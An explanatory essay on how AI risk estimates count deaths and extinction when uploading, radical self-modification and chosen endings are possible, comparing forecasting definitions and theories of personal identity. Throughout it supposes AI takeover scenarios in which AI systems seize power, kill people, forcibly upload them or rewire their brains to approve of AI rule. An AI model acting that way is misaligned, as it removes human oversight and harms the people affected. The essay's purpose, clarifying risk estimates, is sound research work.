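# Whether uploading, chosen self-modification and chosen endings count as human survival in AI risk estimates

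## What does it mean to say that people survive AI?

AI risk estimates give how likely researchers and forecasters think artificial intelligence is to kill people, end the human species or ruin its long-term future. Some cover everything that could go wrong in a century. Others assume that AI systems have already seized power and cover only what happens to people afterwards. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, guesses that about half of the people alive at the time of a takeover would die, in expectation, and that literal human extinction would be about 25% likely.

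Figures like these depend on who counts as dead. That question rarely comes up in ordinary life, but these scenarios involve technology that nobody has yet. A person's mind might run on a computer. People might change their own minds until little of their old character remained, or live for as long as they wished and then choose to stop living. An AI system that cared only slightly about people might prefer to keep them on a computer because that would use fewer resources. Redwood Research estimates that it would take something like a trillionth of the resources the AI could eventually reach, compared with perhaps a billionth or less for leaving the Earth intact. Whether such people have survived depends partly on how survival is defined, and estimates seldom define it.

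### Takeover, extinction, catastrophe and loss of control

An *AI takeover* is an outcome in which AI systems that humans do not control hold effectively all power. Redwood Research excludes cases where the AI systems gained their power by trading with humans and largely kept their side of the deals, and cases where emulated human minds hold an appreciable share of the power. Under this definition, the treatment of uploads affects both whether a takeover has happened and who counts as having died in it.

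*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) uses *human extinction* in the strict biological sense, meaning that no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains. A disaster that killed billions but left a few thousand people alive would not be extinction in this sense. Even if the survivors could no longer have children, extinction would come only when the last of them died. Anyone who counts uploads or altered descendants as human is using a different definition, under which humanity could survive after the last member of *Homo sapiens* had died.

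*Existential catastrophe* is a wider term than *extinction*. It means the permanent loss of most of the value the future could have had, and the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord both treat extinction as only one way that could happen.

*Loss of control* is the loosest of these terms. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reviewed the definitions in use and found that they share the idea that people can no longer effectively manage, direct or intervene in what AI systems do. The definitions otherwise differ. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI leaves open that people might regain control, while the International AI Safety Report describes a situation with no clear path to regaining it. The scale that Stix and colleagues propose runs from mishaps that are easy to contain up to human extinction, so the term can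 apply whether or not anyone has died. The relevant case here is loss of control that kills nobody.

Extinction, existential catastrophe and loss of control without deaths can each happen alone, though public debate often groups them together. Suppose that over several generations everyone chooses to upload and people stop having biological children. The uploads carry on with science, friendship and whatever else people had hoped the future would hold. *Homo sapiens* is then extinct, but if the uploads' lives are worth as much as the lives they replaced, there has been no existential catastrophe. Nobody has lost control of an AI system either. Sienicki and Sienicki classify extinction as existential in the disasters they study, but only on the assumption that humanity's prospects end with the species. They accept that an analyst who counts successors as carrying those prospects forward would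 have to define continuity and revise the classification.

An existential catastrophe can happen without human extinction or loss of control over AI. For example, states could fight a war with AI weapons that follow every order. Millions of people could survive, but if the war destroyed so much that no later society could ever rebuild, most of what the future could have held would be lost.

Loss of control could occur on its own if, for example, the AI systems that run ports and power grids stopped accepting correction, nobody died, and engineers found a way to replace the systems after ten years. A definition that requires loss of control to be irreversible would exclude this case. The case would be much graver if the engineers never succeeded. Even if nobody died, a healthy, prosperous population that had permanently lost its say over the future would have suffered an existential catastrophe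 in Sienicki and Sienicki's sense, provided the loss reduced humanity's potential severely enough.

### What an upload would be

An *upload*, or whole brain emulation, is a person's mind running on a computer, based on a detailed scan of their brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers would make one. They would record the living brain's activity, then preserve the brain with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice under an electron microscope. Software would trace the neurons from slice to slice, and people would correct its mistakes. From the resulting map, the researchers would build a network of simulated neurons with the same wiring and adjust its settings until it reproduced the recorded activity. They would then run it with a simulated or robotic body to supply sensations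 and carry out movements.

Zanichelli and colleagues call a model an emulation only if it produces the right behaviour through the same internal causes as the brain, at some chosen level of detail, whereas a simulation only has to get the behaviour right. Their example is a language model trained on somebody's diary. It may write convincingly in the diarist's voice, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it will probably make up an answer. An emulation would find the memory or report that it was missing.

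A dispute about a fruit fly in March 2026 showed how easily people confuse the two. The start-up Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly walking, grooming and feeding beside a display of a model of a fly's brain, and its chief executive announced that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. As *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* explains, the brain model only chose among a few actions, and a separate body model that could already walk and groom carried them out. A few lines of ordinary code in place of the brain model would have produced much the same video. Eon's own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), more modestly described the work as a first step.

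In Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, one test of an upload is whether it carries the memories or connection strengths of a particular individual. Without them, it is a generic model. By that test, a computer could run a fully working human brain without anyone having survived.

The scan that produces a map this detailed destroys the brain, so *destructive scanning* leaves a dead body and, some time later, a running program. The other route people discuss is *gradual replacement*, in which surgeons or tiny machines would swap neurons for artificial parts a few at a time until no biological brain was left. The two procedures could end with identical software, but gradual replacement need not include a moment when the person is plainly dead and the program has not yet started. Many people view the case differently because of this.

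All of this is a long way off. By September 2026 researchers had mapped all 166,000 neurons in the central nervous system of a male fruit fly, as Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system* reports, but nobody had uploaded even a fly. Such a map gives the number of connections between neurons but, as Mineault (2026) points out in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, leaves out their exact strength and timing. *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, a web summary by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, puts the largest piece of human brain mapped in comparable detail at about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes the emulation of a human brain as "likely a few decades away".

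Those timescales assume something like today's research effort, and AI systems powerful enough to take over might work much faster. Even so, forecasters doubt that uploading would come immediately. *Five years after AGI, will human mind uploading have happened?* (will_aldred, 2024), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, asks about the first five years after the arrival of AI with broadly human-level abilities. In November 2025, the 76 forecasters put the probability at 1%. But Redwood Research considers extinction at any time within 300 years of a takeover, which leaves far more time for uploads to appear.

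### Changing oneself and choosing to stop

*Radical self-modification* is a change to a person's values, memories or abilities so large that one could doubt whether the same person remains. Learning a language is far too small a change to count. But suppose that over a century a woman enlarges her memory, then has her temperament adjusted, then drops the attachments that no longer suit her new temperament, and continues in this way. She wants each change when she makes it, but by the end she shares no projects and few memories with the person who began. She could do this in a living human body or as an upload, where editing would presumably be easier. If an AI system instead rewired her brain so that she approved of its rule, that would not be self-modification, because she would not have chosen the change.

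An *informed decision to stop* is a choice to cease existing, made with adequate understanding by someone who could have continued. A person who stops because an AI system lied to them about their future lacks that understanding. A patient with days to live who declines one last treatment may understand everything, but could not have continued for much longer. The central case is someone in good health, perhaps several hundred years old, who could go on but decides that they have had enough.

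### Whether this person survives, how many do, and whether humanity does

"Will we survive AI?" can mean whether a particular person still exists after being uploaded or after a century of alterations. It can also mean how many people will survive, which estimates of expected deaths address. Or it can mean whether humanity as a whole will survive, which is usually what people have in mind when they talk about extinction.

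Individuals, humanity and the biological species don't always survive together. Everyone now alive will probably be dead in 130 years even if nothing goes wrong, and humanity can carry on without them. If everyone uploads, every individual may survive while the biological species ends. Two analysts who agree that 600 people died can also disagree about which people those were.

### Three ways of counting the same 1,000 people

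Three rules for deciding who counts as dead cover most of the disagreement. Under the *biological rule*, only living human organisms are survivors. Under the *continuity rule*, anyone whose psychology continues is a survivor, whatever it runs on. Psychological continuity means overlapping chains of memory, intention, belief and character that link a person at one time to a person at another. Philosophers dispute whether such chains are enough for survival. Under the *consent rule*, uploading, alteration or ceasing to exist is not a death if the person gave informed consent to it or would accept it after learning the relevant facts and thinking them through. The counting in Redwood Research's notes is close to the consent rule.

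Each rule reflects something people feel about their own survival. Caitlin Lienkaemper, a neuroscientist who appears in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, says "I am my body as much as I am my thoughts", and would not consider herself meaningfully alive if she existed only as thoughts on a computer. Someone who cares mainly about carrying out their plans may prefer the continuity rule. The consent rule will appeal to people who object more to being forced to upload than to uploading itself.

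An invented case shows how much depends on the choice. A town has 1,000 people when AI systems take over. The AI systems kill 500 of them. Another 200 choose uploading, understanding well what it involves, and the scan destroys their bodies. The AI systems upload 100 more by the same method against their will, and these people still reject what happened after thinking it through. Another 100, equally well informed, choose radical changes to their minds and go on living in human bodies. The last 100 carry on as before. In this example, all the uploads are faithful, so memory and character carry over.

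| What happens | People | Biological rule | Continuity rule | Consent rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems kill them | 500 | dead | dead | dead |
| They choose uploading | 200 | dead | alive | alive |
| AI systems upload them against their will | 100 | dead | alive | dead |
| They choose radical changes of mind | 100 | alive | alive or dead | alive |
| They carry on as before | 100 | alive | alive | alive |
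| **Total dead** | **1,000** | **800** | **500 or 600** | **600** |

The biological rule gives 800 deaths, because only 200 living human bodies are left. The continuity rule gives 500 if the altered people remain connected closely enough to their earlier selves, and 600 if they do not. The consent rule gives 600. Analysts who agree on what happened in this town could therefore report a death rate of 50%, 60% or 80%.

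The two totals of 600 include different people. If the altered people are not continuous enough, the continuity rule adds them to the 500 whom the AI systems killed and counts the unwilling uploads as living. The consent rule adds the unwilling uploads to the 500 and counts the altered people as living. Analysts who use the two rules agree on the total but disagree about 200 of the town's 1,000 people. A policy that stopped forced uploading would save 100 lives by the consent rule and none by the continuity rule.

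The willing and unwilling uploads went through the same procedure, and only the consent rule separates them. The rule counts 100 minds as dead even though they are running on a computer and can object to what was done to them. It also makes the death count depend on what people would later think. If 60 of the 100 unwilling uploads would accept their new lives on reflection, the death count falls from 600 to 540, although nothing about the scan has changed.

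Now suppose that 50 of the people who carried on as before make an informed decision to end their lives. The biological total rises to 850 and the continuity total to 550 or 650. The consent total stays at 600, because none of the 50 died against their will.

So far, humanity has survived under all three rules, even if the town is all that remains of it, because some people still live in human bodies much as they always did. If all of those people then die of old age without having children, only the 300 uploads are left. Humans are then extinct under the biological rule. There are 300 survivors under the continuity rule and, in the original version of the case, 200 under the consent rule.

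## How do published estimates define death and extinction?

Few published estimates of AI risk explain how they count uploads, people who have modified themselves and people who choose to die. Ryan Greenblatt covers this most fully, in the footnotes to his 2025 notes for Redwood Research. Most other forecasters have asked only how many people will be alive, and some surveys have combined extinction with other bad outcomes in a single question.

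### Greenblatt's footnotes

Under Greenblatt's definition, someone counts as dead if they are modified without their informed consent and either would consider the change about as bad as death or worse, or become an extremely different person because of it. His example of an extremely different person is someone whose preferences change so wildly that they act very differently from how they otherwise would have. He wants the definition to cover an AI system that rewires everyone's brain to make them approve of it, though he thinks this unlikely.

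People whose brains an AI system had rewired in this way would say they were delighted, but they would still count as dead under Greenblatt's definition, because becoming an extremely different person is enough whether or not the new person approves. Greenblatt gives no threshold for "extremely". A man would clearly still be alive if an AI system changed his taste in music and would probably be dead by this definition if it replaced his loyalties, ambitions and politics, but there are many cases in between.

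Only modifications can count as death in this way. In another footnote, Greenblatt notes that living people could also suffer outcomes that are as bad as death but are not death. He would therefore count a prisoner whom an AI system torments for decades as alive, but count someone as dead if the system altered their mind in a way they would find equally bad.

Under Greenblatt's definition, uploading someone without their consent counts as killing them if they would not be fine with it on reflection. Their objection may be to what happens after the scan. Suppose an AI system uploads two people by force. One comes to accept her new life in a pleasant simulated city. The other is given centuries of dull work and never accepts it, so only the second upload counts as a death.

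Greenblatt counts uploaded people as alive if they consented or would be fine with it on reflection. Taken literally, this means that someone who bitterly regrets being uploaded is alive if they agreed to it, but dead if an AI system uploaded them by force. Greenblatt asks for "informed consent" to modifications but writes only of "consensual" uploads, so it is less clear how he would count someone who agreed to upload after an AI system had misled them.

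The definition is also stricter about changes of character than about uploading. Greenblatt counts people whom an AI system uploads by force as alive if they would accept it on reflection, but counts people whom it turns into someone extremely different as dead, even if they would have accepted the change. This would make sense if people consist mainly of their psychology, because moving a mind to a computer would then threaten a person less than replacing their character. However, Greenblatt does not argue for any theory of personal identity.

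His definition of extinction requires every human in the universe to be dead in the sense above, so one person who had willingly uploaded and was still running would be enough to prevent it. The takeover must also cause the extinction, which must happen within 300 years of the takeover. If AI systems made everyone infertile, the last person would die well within that period and the case would count. It would not count if they kept a human population for 400 years and then wiped it out, or if an unrelated asteroid killed everyone 50 years after the takeover.

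The 300-year limit applies only to extinction. Greenblatt gives no period for his estimate that about half the people alive at takeover would die. Old age alone could eventually push that figure close to 100%, so the estimate makes sense only for deaths that the takeover causes. Those are the deaths he discusses: people whom AI systems kill while seizing power, people who die as a side effect of industrial expansion, and people whom AI systems actively want to kill.

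Greenblatt excludes humans whom an AI system later simulates if they are not "really downstream of currently living humans". Uploads of people alive today are downstream in this sense. If an AI system killed everyone and a century later created simulated people from information about human biology and history, those people would not reverse the extinction.

Finally, Greenblatt does not count it as extinction if humans make an informed decision to stop existing when they could have continued, or to modify themselves into "very inhuman beings". His definition of death also excludes modifications with informed consent, but it has no exception for individuals who decide to stop existing. If a thousand people did so 200 years after a takeover, it would be unclear from his definition whether to count them as deaths. Excluding them would be more consistent with his treatment of extinction, especially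 if the takeover had not driven them to the decision.

### Christiano's separate figures

In 2023, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano answered frequent questions about the chance of a "really bad outcome" with several probabilities. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%. He gave a 20% chance that most humans would die within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, and a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future in that time. He described the numbers as rough guesses that could change from one day to the next.

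These outcomes overlap. Takeover accounted for 11 of the 20 percentage points Christiano gave to most humans dying, and other causes for the remaining 9. He therefore thought a takeover might well leave most people alive. He also thought humanity could ruin its future without a takeover. Even if every takeover counts towards the 46% he gave to a ruined future, other causes must account for 24 percentage points of it.

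When readers asked, Christiano said that by "most" he meant more than half. The 20% is therefore not an estimate of extinction, since it could include an outcome with three billion survivors. He gave no rule for uploads, altered people or informed decisions to stop. Suppose five billion of eight billion people chose to upload within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI. Most humans would have died under the biological rule but not under the continuity rule. Whether humanity had messed up its future would depend instead on how good the uploads' lives were and what they could go on to do. Separate figures at least let readers see which estimate depends on how uploads are counted.

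### Extinction as a population below 5,000

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, used a population threshold instead of literal extinction. Rose Hadshar, in an account written with the institute, gives the question as the probability that AI will "cause human extinction or reduce the global population below 5,000". The 169 participants included experts and superforecasters, generalists with a strong record on shorter-range questions. For 2100, the median was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. The organisers also asked about a catastrophe in which more than 10% of humans die within five years, for which the medians were 2.13% and 12% respectively.

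Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that four months of discussion did not move either side much. Both groups answered the same question, so the eightfold gap in their extinction forecasts probably reflects their views of AI more than the definition.

A threshold of 5,000 people can give odd results when few people survive. If 4,000 people survived in one valley, with farms and children, the outcome would count the same as extinction. It would not count that way if an AI system kept 6,000 people in an enclosure and let nobody else live.

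Uploads raise a larger problem, because the answer depends on whether the "global population" includes them. If eight billion people chose to upload, the population would stay at eight billion counting uploads, but fall to zero counting only living human bodies. The threshold's only way to distinguish people who chose to stop living from people whom an AI system killed is its requirement that AI be the cause. That requirement is hard to apply if people decided freely but AI gave them the means.

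McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, kept the tournament's threshold and asked whether the human population would fall below 5,000 at any time before 2100, with AI as a proximate cause. A population that dropped to 4,000 and later recovered would therefore still count. The experts in that study, whom the researchers describe as highly concerned about AI, gave an average of 17%, compared with 3% in the tournament.

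After the tournament, the organisers asked participants about "human extinction" again, this time supposing that AI able to replace human labour had arrived by 2070. Superforecasters answered 1% for 2100 and 3% for 2200. The organisers did not define the term further, so participants had to decide for themselves whether a few thousand survivors or a world of uploads would count as extinction, and two people with the same expectations could have given different answers.

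Readers can also mix up the definitions when they compare estimates. The philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe by 2120 at about one in six, defining existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Hadshar points out that this definition is strictly broader than the tournament's and that Ord's estimate runs to a later date. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* nevertheless describes Ord's figure as a 16% chance of extinction by 2100, sixteen times the superforecasters' figure for extinction from all causes. Part of that gap comes from comparing different outcomes, though part may reflect disagreement about the risk.

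### Biological humans on Metaculus and Manifold

On Metaculus, about 1,800 forecasters have answered *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (jzima, 2017) and put the chance at 1%. Another 142 answered *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (will_aldred, 2024) and put the chance at 2%. lbiii (2024) used the threshold from *Conditional Trees* to ask on Metaculus whether AI will cause the population to fall below 5,000 before 2100, and forecasters also put that chance at 2%.

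Forecasters give AI alone a 2% chance of causing near-extinction by 2100, while they give extinction from any cause only a 1% chance. The two figures are consistent if some of the probability is for outcomes with between one and 4,999 survivors. But only 76 people had answered the question about AI, so the difference may reflect who took part.

Manifold's *Will humanity go extinct before 2030?*, a question on which people bet play money, uses a definition of "human" from Metaculus. Under this definition, humans are biological creatures who either descend from people alive around the year 2000 through an unbroken chain of live births or could have viable offspring with such people. The definition explicitly excludes AI systems, "ems" (uploads) and genetically engineered beings of a different species who grew up in artificial wombs. Humanity does not count as extinct if even one human is alive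 anywhere in the observable universe.

The Metaculus definition is a generous version of the biological rule. Someone's distant descendants could look and think nothing like people today and still count as human, as long as each was born to a mother. Changes to the mind make no difference. If an AI system rewired everyone's brain without consent and made them all extremely different people, Greenblatt would call it extinction, but under the Metaculus definition everyone would still be human and alive.

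The two definitions also disagree in the opposite direction. If everyone willingly uploaded, Greenblatt would not call it extinction, but the Manifold question would resolve as "yes". The person who wrote the question confirmed this in the comments. The answer would also be "yes" if everyone made an informed decision to stop living, because it depends only on whether any living human remains.

Another question, Manifold's *If humanity survives to 2100, what will experts believe was the correct level of AI risk for us to assess in 2023?*, uses a definition much closer to the consent rule. It defines "humanity" to include any non-biological successors that biological humans "voluntarily turned into". Willing uploads would therefore count as humanity, while the definition does not include people whom an AI system uploaded by force. The definition does not require informed consent or specify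 whether later acceptance could make up for the lack of it. The question also covers fates worse than extinction, so its forecasts should not be compared directly with the 1% on Metaculus, which describes a different outcome.

Some Metaculus forecasters avoid the problem by counting biological and digital people separately. In Metaculus's *Five years after AGI, what will be the biological human population?* (2024), 39 forecasters gave an estimate of 8.89 billion. The same series includes will_aldred's question about whether uploading will have happened, and another about how many digital people there will be if there are any. The central estimate for the number of digital people was 375,000, with a range from 659 to 377 million. Someone who accepts uploads as people can add the two numbers, and anyone else can use only the first. The central estimate is so small beside the biological population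 that the choice would hardly affect the total over five years, but it could matter far more over Greenblatt's 300 years.

### Surveys that combine extinction with disempowerment

In 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. They gave a median probability of 5% that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be extremely bad, with human extinction as the example. Other questions in the survey combined extinction with permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. A commenter on a Manifold question about the survey pointed out that the wording changed the answers, with a median of 10% for a question about losing control of AI.

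None of these percentages is a probability of extinction alone. Someone who answers 5% may think that a bad outcome would kill everyone, or that it would leave people living comfortably under AI systems they can never remove. Combining the outcomes makes sense if both would destroy most of what people value about the future, but readers cannot calculate an expected number of deaths from the answer or tell what respondents assumed about uploads.

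A newer survey has the same problem. In February 2026, before that year's Summit on Existential Security, organisers asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The attendees were mostly leaders and researchers in AI safety and existential risk. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. People who choose to work on these risks are more likely than others to think them high, so the figures don't represent AI researchers in general.

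The respondents' comments show that they interpreted the question in different ways. One would not call it disempowerment if people's considered preferences still had a major influence on the future, even if humans in their present form no longer existed. Another made an exception for a future in which people deliberately handed power to a successor species that kept many of their values. A third put the probability of extinction alone below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment was a significant possibility, and added that it might not be bad. If everyone became an upload and the uploads governed themselves, the first two would probably answer "no", while someone who used the biological rule would answer "yes".

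### Who counts as alive under each definition

In the table below, "no rule" means that the wording of the estimate or question does not settle the case.

| Estimate or question | Chosen uploading | Forced uploading | Radical change of mind | Informed decision to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research, deaths | alive | dead, unless the person would accept it on reflection | alive with informed consent; without it, dead if the change is extreme or as bad as death | no rule |
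| Redwood Research, extinction | prevents extinction | prevents extinction if the person would accept it on reflection | prevents extinction if chosen with informed consent | not extinction |
| Christiano (2023) | no rule | no rule | no rule | no rule |
| Threshold of 5,000, in the tournament and in McCaslin and colleagues | depends on who belongs to the population | depends on who belongs to the population | alive if still human | lowers the population |
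| Metaculus definition, as Manifold uses it | not human | not human | alive | extinction if nobody remains |
| Manifold, on the correct level of risk | part of humanity | not among the successors it includes | no rule for people who stay biological | no rule |
| AI Impacts survey | no rule | no rule | no rule | no rule |
| 2026 survey of AI safety leaders | no rule | no rule | no rule | no rule |

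### Why forecasters prefer headcounts

Forecasters need questions whose answers people can agree on afterwards. In its follow-up to the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute wanted a definition of existential catastrophe close to Ord's. Josh Rosenberg of the institute explains in *All of Jhrosenberg's Comments + Replies* that after interviewing experts, the team struggled to find satisfactory criteria for an "unrecoverable dystopia" or the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. It settled on extinction or "unrecoverable collapse", which it defined as world output below $1 trillion a year, in 2022 dollars, or a population below one million, with either beginning before 2100 and lasting at least a million years.

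Output and population can be measured, but this definition leaves out much of what worried Ord. If AI systems seized power, built an enormous economy and kept two million people alive in misery forever, output and population would both be above the limits. This would not count as a collapse, although humanity would have lost almost everything it could have hoped for. Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* acknowledges a similar problem with the project's definition of AI takeover, which may not match people's intuitions about which futures are good or bad.

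Greenblatt's suggestion in the same exchange with Rosenberg shows why a closer match is difficult. He would call it a takeover if the AI systems in control were never meant to be humanity's successors, or if they were but turned out to be misaligned in important ways. One sign of misalignment would be that the people who appointed them later thought it would have been much better to appoint better-aligned systems or to keep control themselves. This separates willingly handing over power from making a terrible mistake, but a judge would have to work out what the people who made the decision would think in hindsight. Greenblatt called the complexity unfortunate.

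For questions beyond 2030, the organisers rewarded participants for predicting what other forecasters would answer, so nobody in the tournament had to wait until 2100 for a score. Participants still needed a shared understanding of the outcome. If half of them counted universal uploading as extinction and the other half did not, someone could predict the others' views of AI perfectly but get their answers wrong.

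By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's near-term questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. That gives little reason to prefer either group's forecast of extinction, but the comparison was possible only because the questions had clear answers.

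A headcount still requires a decision about whom to count. Under the Metaculus definition, a judge could usually decide by checking for a living human body. If an AI system had uploaded a million people by force, a judge using Greenblatt's definition would have to find out whether each of them would accept the uploading on reflection. The same AI system might control what they knew and whether they could answer freely.

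Another option is to leave the judgment to people in the future. One Manifold question asks what share of the people born in various years will be living in 3000. People who are no longer "basic unmodified humans" count if there is wide agreement that they are still alive in some form. Traders estimated 15% for people born in 2020. They had to predict both which minds would exist in 3000 and what people then would believe about personal identity.

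## Would a person survive being uploaded?

Deciding whether to count uploads among the living means taking a side in an old dispute about what makes someone the same person over time. In *Mind Uploading* (2014), an excerpt from his 2010 paper *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, the philosopher David Chalmers separates the question of whether an upload would be conscious from the question of whether it would be the person whose brain was scanned. An upload could have a rich and happy inner life and still be a different person.

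Being exactly like a person is different from being that person. Chalmers imagines a twin who matches him molecule for molecule and so has the same kinds of experience. If someone killed Chalmers and spared the twin, Chalmers would still be dead. A perfect match between a brain and an upload is therefore not enough to show that the person survived. Theories of personal identity try to explain what else survival requires.

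### What the main theories imply

According to the philosopher Eric Olson, people are human animals, and each of us lasts exactly as long as the living organism does. A destructive scan kills the organism. The program that runs afterwards doesn't breathe or digest, so it is not an organism, and uploading is death no matter how accurate the copy is. Olson's best-known argument for this view starts from the animal sitting in your chair. It has a working human brain, so presumably it thinks. If you were something other than the animal, two beings would be thinking your thoughts, and you could never tell which of them you were.

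Olson raises a similar puzzle about computers in *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism* (2017). A person who moved into a computer could not be the computer, because it was there before the person arrived. If running the program also made the computer conscious, there would be two conscious beings with the same memories, and one of them would remember a life it never had. Believers in uploading therefore have to hold that the person is something a computer runs. Brenner examines several candidates for what an uploaded person could be in *Personal Ontology and Life after Death, Part 2* (2024), including a soul, a physical part of the computer and a pattern.

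Many people disagree with the organism view about brain transplants. If surgeons moved a woman's brain into another body and she woke with all her memories, most of us would say that she had a new body, even though most of the original animal would still be on the operating table. On the brain view, she goes where her brain goes and survives as long as enough of it keeps working to support a mind. Destructive scanning cuts the brain into slices, so the brain view also counts uploading as death.

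Under psychological theories, survival requires psychological continuity with the right kind of cause, not any particular body or brain. If a random-number generator happened to produce a mind exactly like yours, you would not have survived, because the match would be a coincidence. An upload's memories come from the original person's through the scan, so under most versions of the theory the person survives. But under some versions only the normal cause counts, the continued working of the same brain, so the person dies in the scanner.

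Other philosophers think that being the same person is a further fact, beyond any facts about bodies and psychology. For some of them, it is having the same soul. These views alone don't settle whether a person would survive uploading. A soul might or might not follow the memories into the computer, and nobody could find out by asking the upload, since it would claim to be the same person either way.

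Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that what matters in survival is psychological continuity and connectedness, which he called Relation R, rather than identity. Relation R and identity go together in ordinary life, so people mistake one for the other. On his view, if an upload stands in Relation R to the person who was scanned, uploading is about as good as ordinary survival, whether or not the upload is strictly the same person.

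| Theory | What has to continue | After a destructive scan | After gradual replacement of the whole brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organism view | the living human animal | dead | perhaps alive while the body lives |
| Brain view | enough of the working brain | dead | depends on whether artificial parts can belong to the same brain |
| Psychological continuity, any cause | memory and character that come from the earlier person | alive, if the upload is conscious | alive, if consciousness lasts |
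| Psychological continuity, normal cause only | the same, through the brain's ordinary working | dead | depends on whether artificial parts count as normal |
| Soul or further fact | something beyond body and psychology | no verdict | no verdict |
| Parfit | Relation R, which matters more than identity | about as good as survival, if the upload is conscious | about as good as survival, if consciousness lasts |

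The organism view is less clear about gradual replacement, because a person with an artificial brain in a living body might still be the same animal, much as a patient with an artificial heart is. But on this view the person would certainly be gone once the body had died and the mind ran on a distant computer.

### Whether an upload would be conscious

An upload without consciousness could tell jokes and describe its childhood, but it would feel nothing. If psychological continuity consisted only of information and behaviour, such an upload would continue the person's psychology perfectly. Most people would still say that nobody had survived, and most accounts of what matters in survival support that view. In the town of 1,000 people, the continuity rule gave 500 deaths, provided that the altered people stayed connected to their earlier selves. If the rule requires experience and the 300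 uploads have none, the total is 800, the same as under the biological rule.

Theories of consciousness differ on whether an upload could be conscious. On biological theories, no nonbiological system can be conscious. On functionalist theories, consciousness depends on how a system is organised, so a computer with the right organisation would be conscious. Chalmers favours functionalism, and his main argument begins with devices that replace neurons one at a time. Each device responds to its neighbours exactly as the old neuron did, so the person's behaviour never changes.

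If the finished upload has no experience, the experience must have disappeared during the process. If it disappeared all at once, a single neuron would have made the difference between a full inner life and none. If it faded, people halfway through would have seen only in black and white, say, while naming every colour correctly and believing that nothing had changed. Chalmers finds both possibilities so implausible that he thinks consciousness would almost certainly last to the end.

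Chalmers's argument will persuade people who doubt that anyone could be so badly wrong about their own experience. A biological theorist can reply that this kind of mistake is to be expected once artificial parts form the person's beliefs. Since the devices reproduce whatever the neurons would have done, the person's reports are no evidence either way. Chalmers also assumes that a computer can reproduce everything relevant that a neuron does. If it can't, the replacement described in the thought experiment could not be carried out.

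Chalmers thinks a simulated mind would really be conscious, just as a simulated computer really computes. Massimo Pigliucci (2014), in *Mind uploading*, a reply in the same book, thinks consciousness is more like rain, which isn't wet when simulated. He compares consciousness with photosynthesis, a biological process that a computer can simulate in detail without making any sugar. The comparison makes his position clear, but it gives someone who isn't already convinced little reason to accept it. Sugar is a substance, and the two philosophers disagree about whether experience resembles a substance or a calculation.

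*Mind Uploading from the Perspective of Mortal Computation* (2026) makes a related objection to the optimistic view that copying the brain's functional organisation would preserve the self. It argues that optimists have simply assumed the copy would be conscious. Mortal computation is computation that depends on the particular hardware doing it and ends when that hardware fails. If brains compute this way, even a complete map of the wiring could leave out something essential.

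A person survives uploading only if the upload is conscious and is the original person. Someone who gives uploads a 60% chance of being conscious, and a conscious upload a 50% chance of being the original person, should put the chance of survival at 30%. For the town's 300 uploads, that comes to 90 expected survivors. But the true number would probably be either 300 or zero, because everyone went through the same procedure.

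### Replacing the brain one neuron at a time

Chalmers uses gradual replacement again to argue about identity. Silicon circuits take over 1% of Dave's brain each month, and after 100 months nothing of the original brain is left. It is hard to believe that Dave dies in the first month, when 99% of his brain is untouched. The second month makes no bigger change than the first, and so on to the end:

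Dave = Dave after 1 month = Dave after 2 months = … = Dave after 100 months

Identity is transitive, which means that if *a* is *b* and *b* is *c*, then *a* is *c*. So the man with the silicon brain is Dave.

One way to avoid this conclusion is to name a month in which Dave dies. This gets harder to defend as the steps get smaller, because eventually replacing a single neuron would have to kill him. Another way is to say that survival comes in degrees and that Dave dies gradually. Chalmers replies that ordinary brains also replace their matter over the years, and that it would be strange to conclude that this is gradually killing everybody.

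If Dave survives replacement over 100 months, he should also survive a faster replacement over 100 hours, and it is hard to see why minutes or seconds should be different. The limit is replacing the whole brain at once, which is a form of destructive uploading. Chalmers is less sure about this last step. When the replacement is slow and the person stays awake, a single stream of consciousness can run from beginning to end, which he regards as very strong grounds for saying that the person survives. The case for an unbroken stream is weaker when large parts of the brain are replaced at once. He is reasonably confident that gradual uploading is a form of survival, but would hesitate to undergo a destructive scan.

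Keith Wiley and Randal Koene (2016) argue in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy* that this caution is misplaced. They compare slow replacement with scan-and-copy, in which technicians use the data from a destructive scan to build an artificial brain. They place instantaneous replacement between the two. In this procedure, devices sit beside the neurons until a master switch puts them all into use at once. All three procedures produce the same artificial brain, atom for atom.

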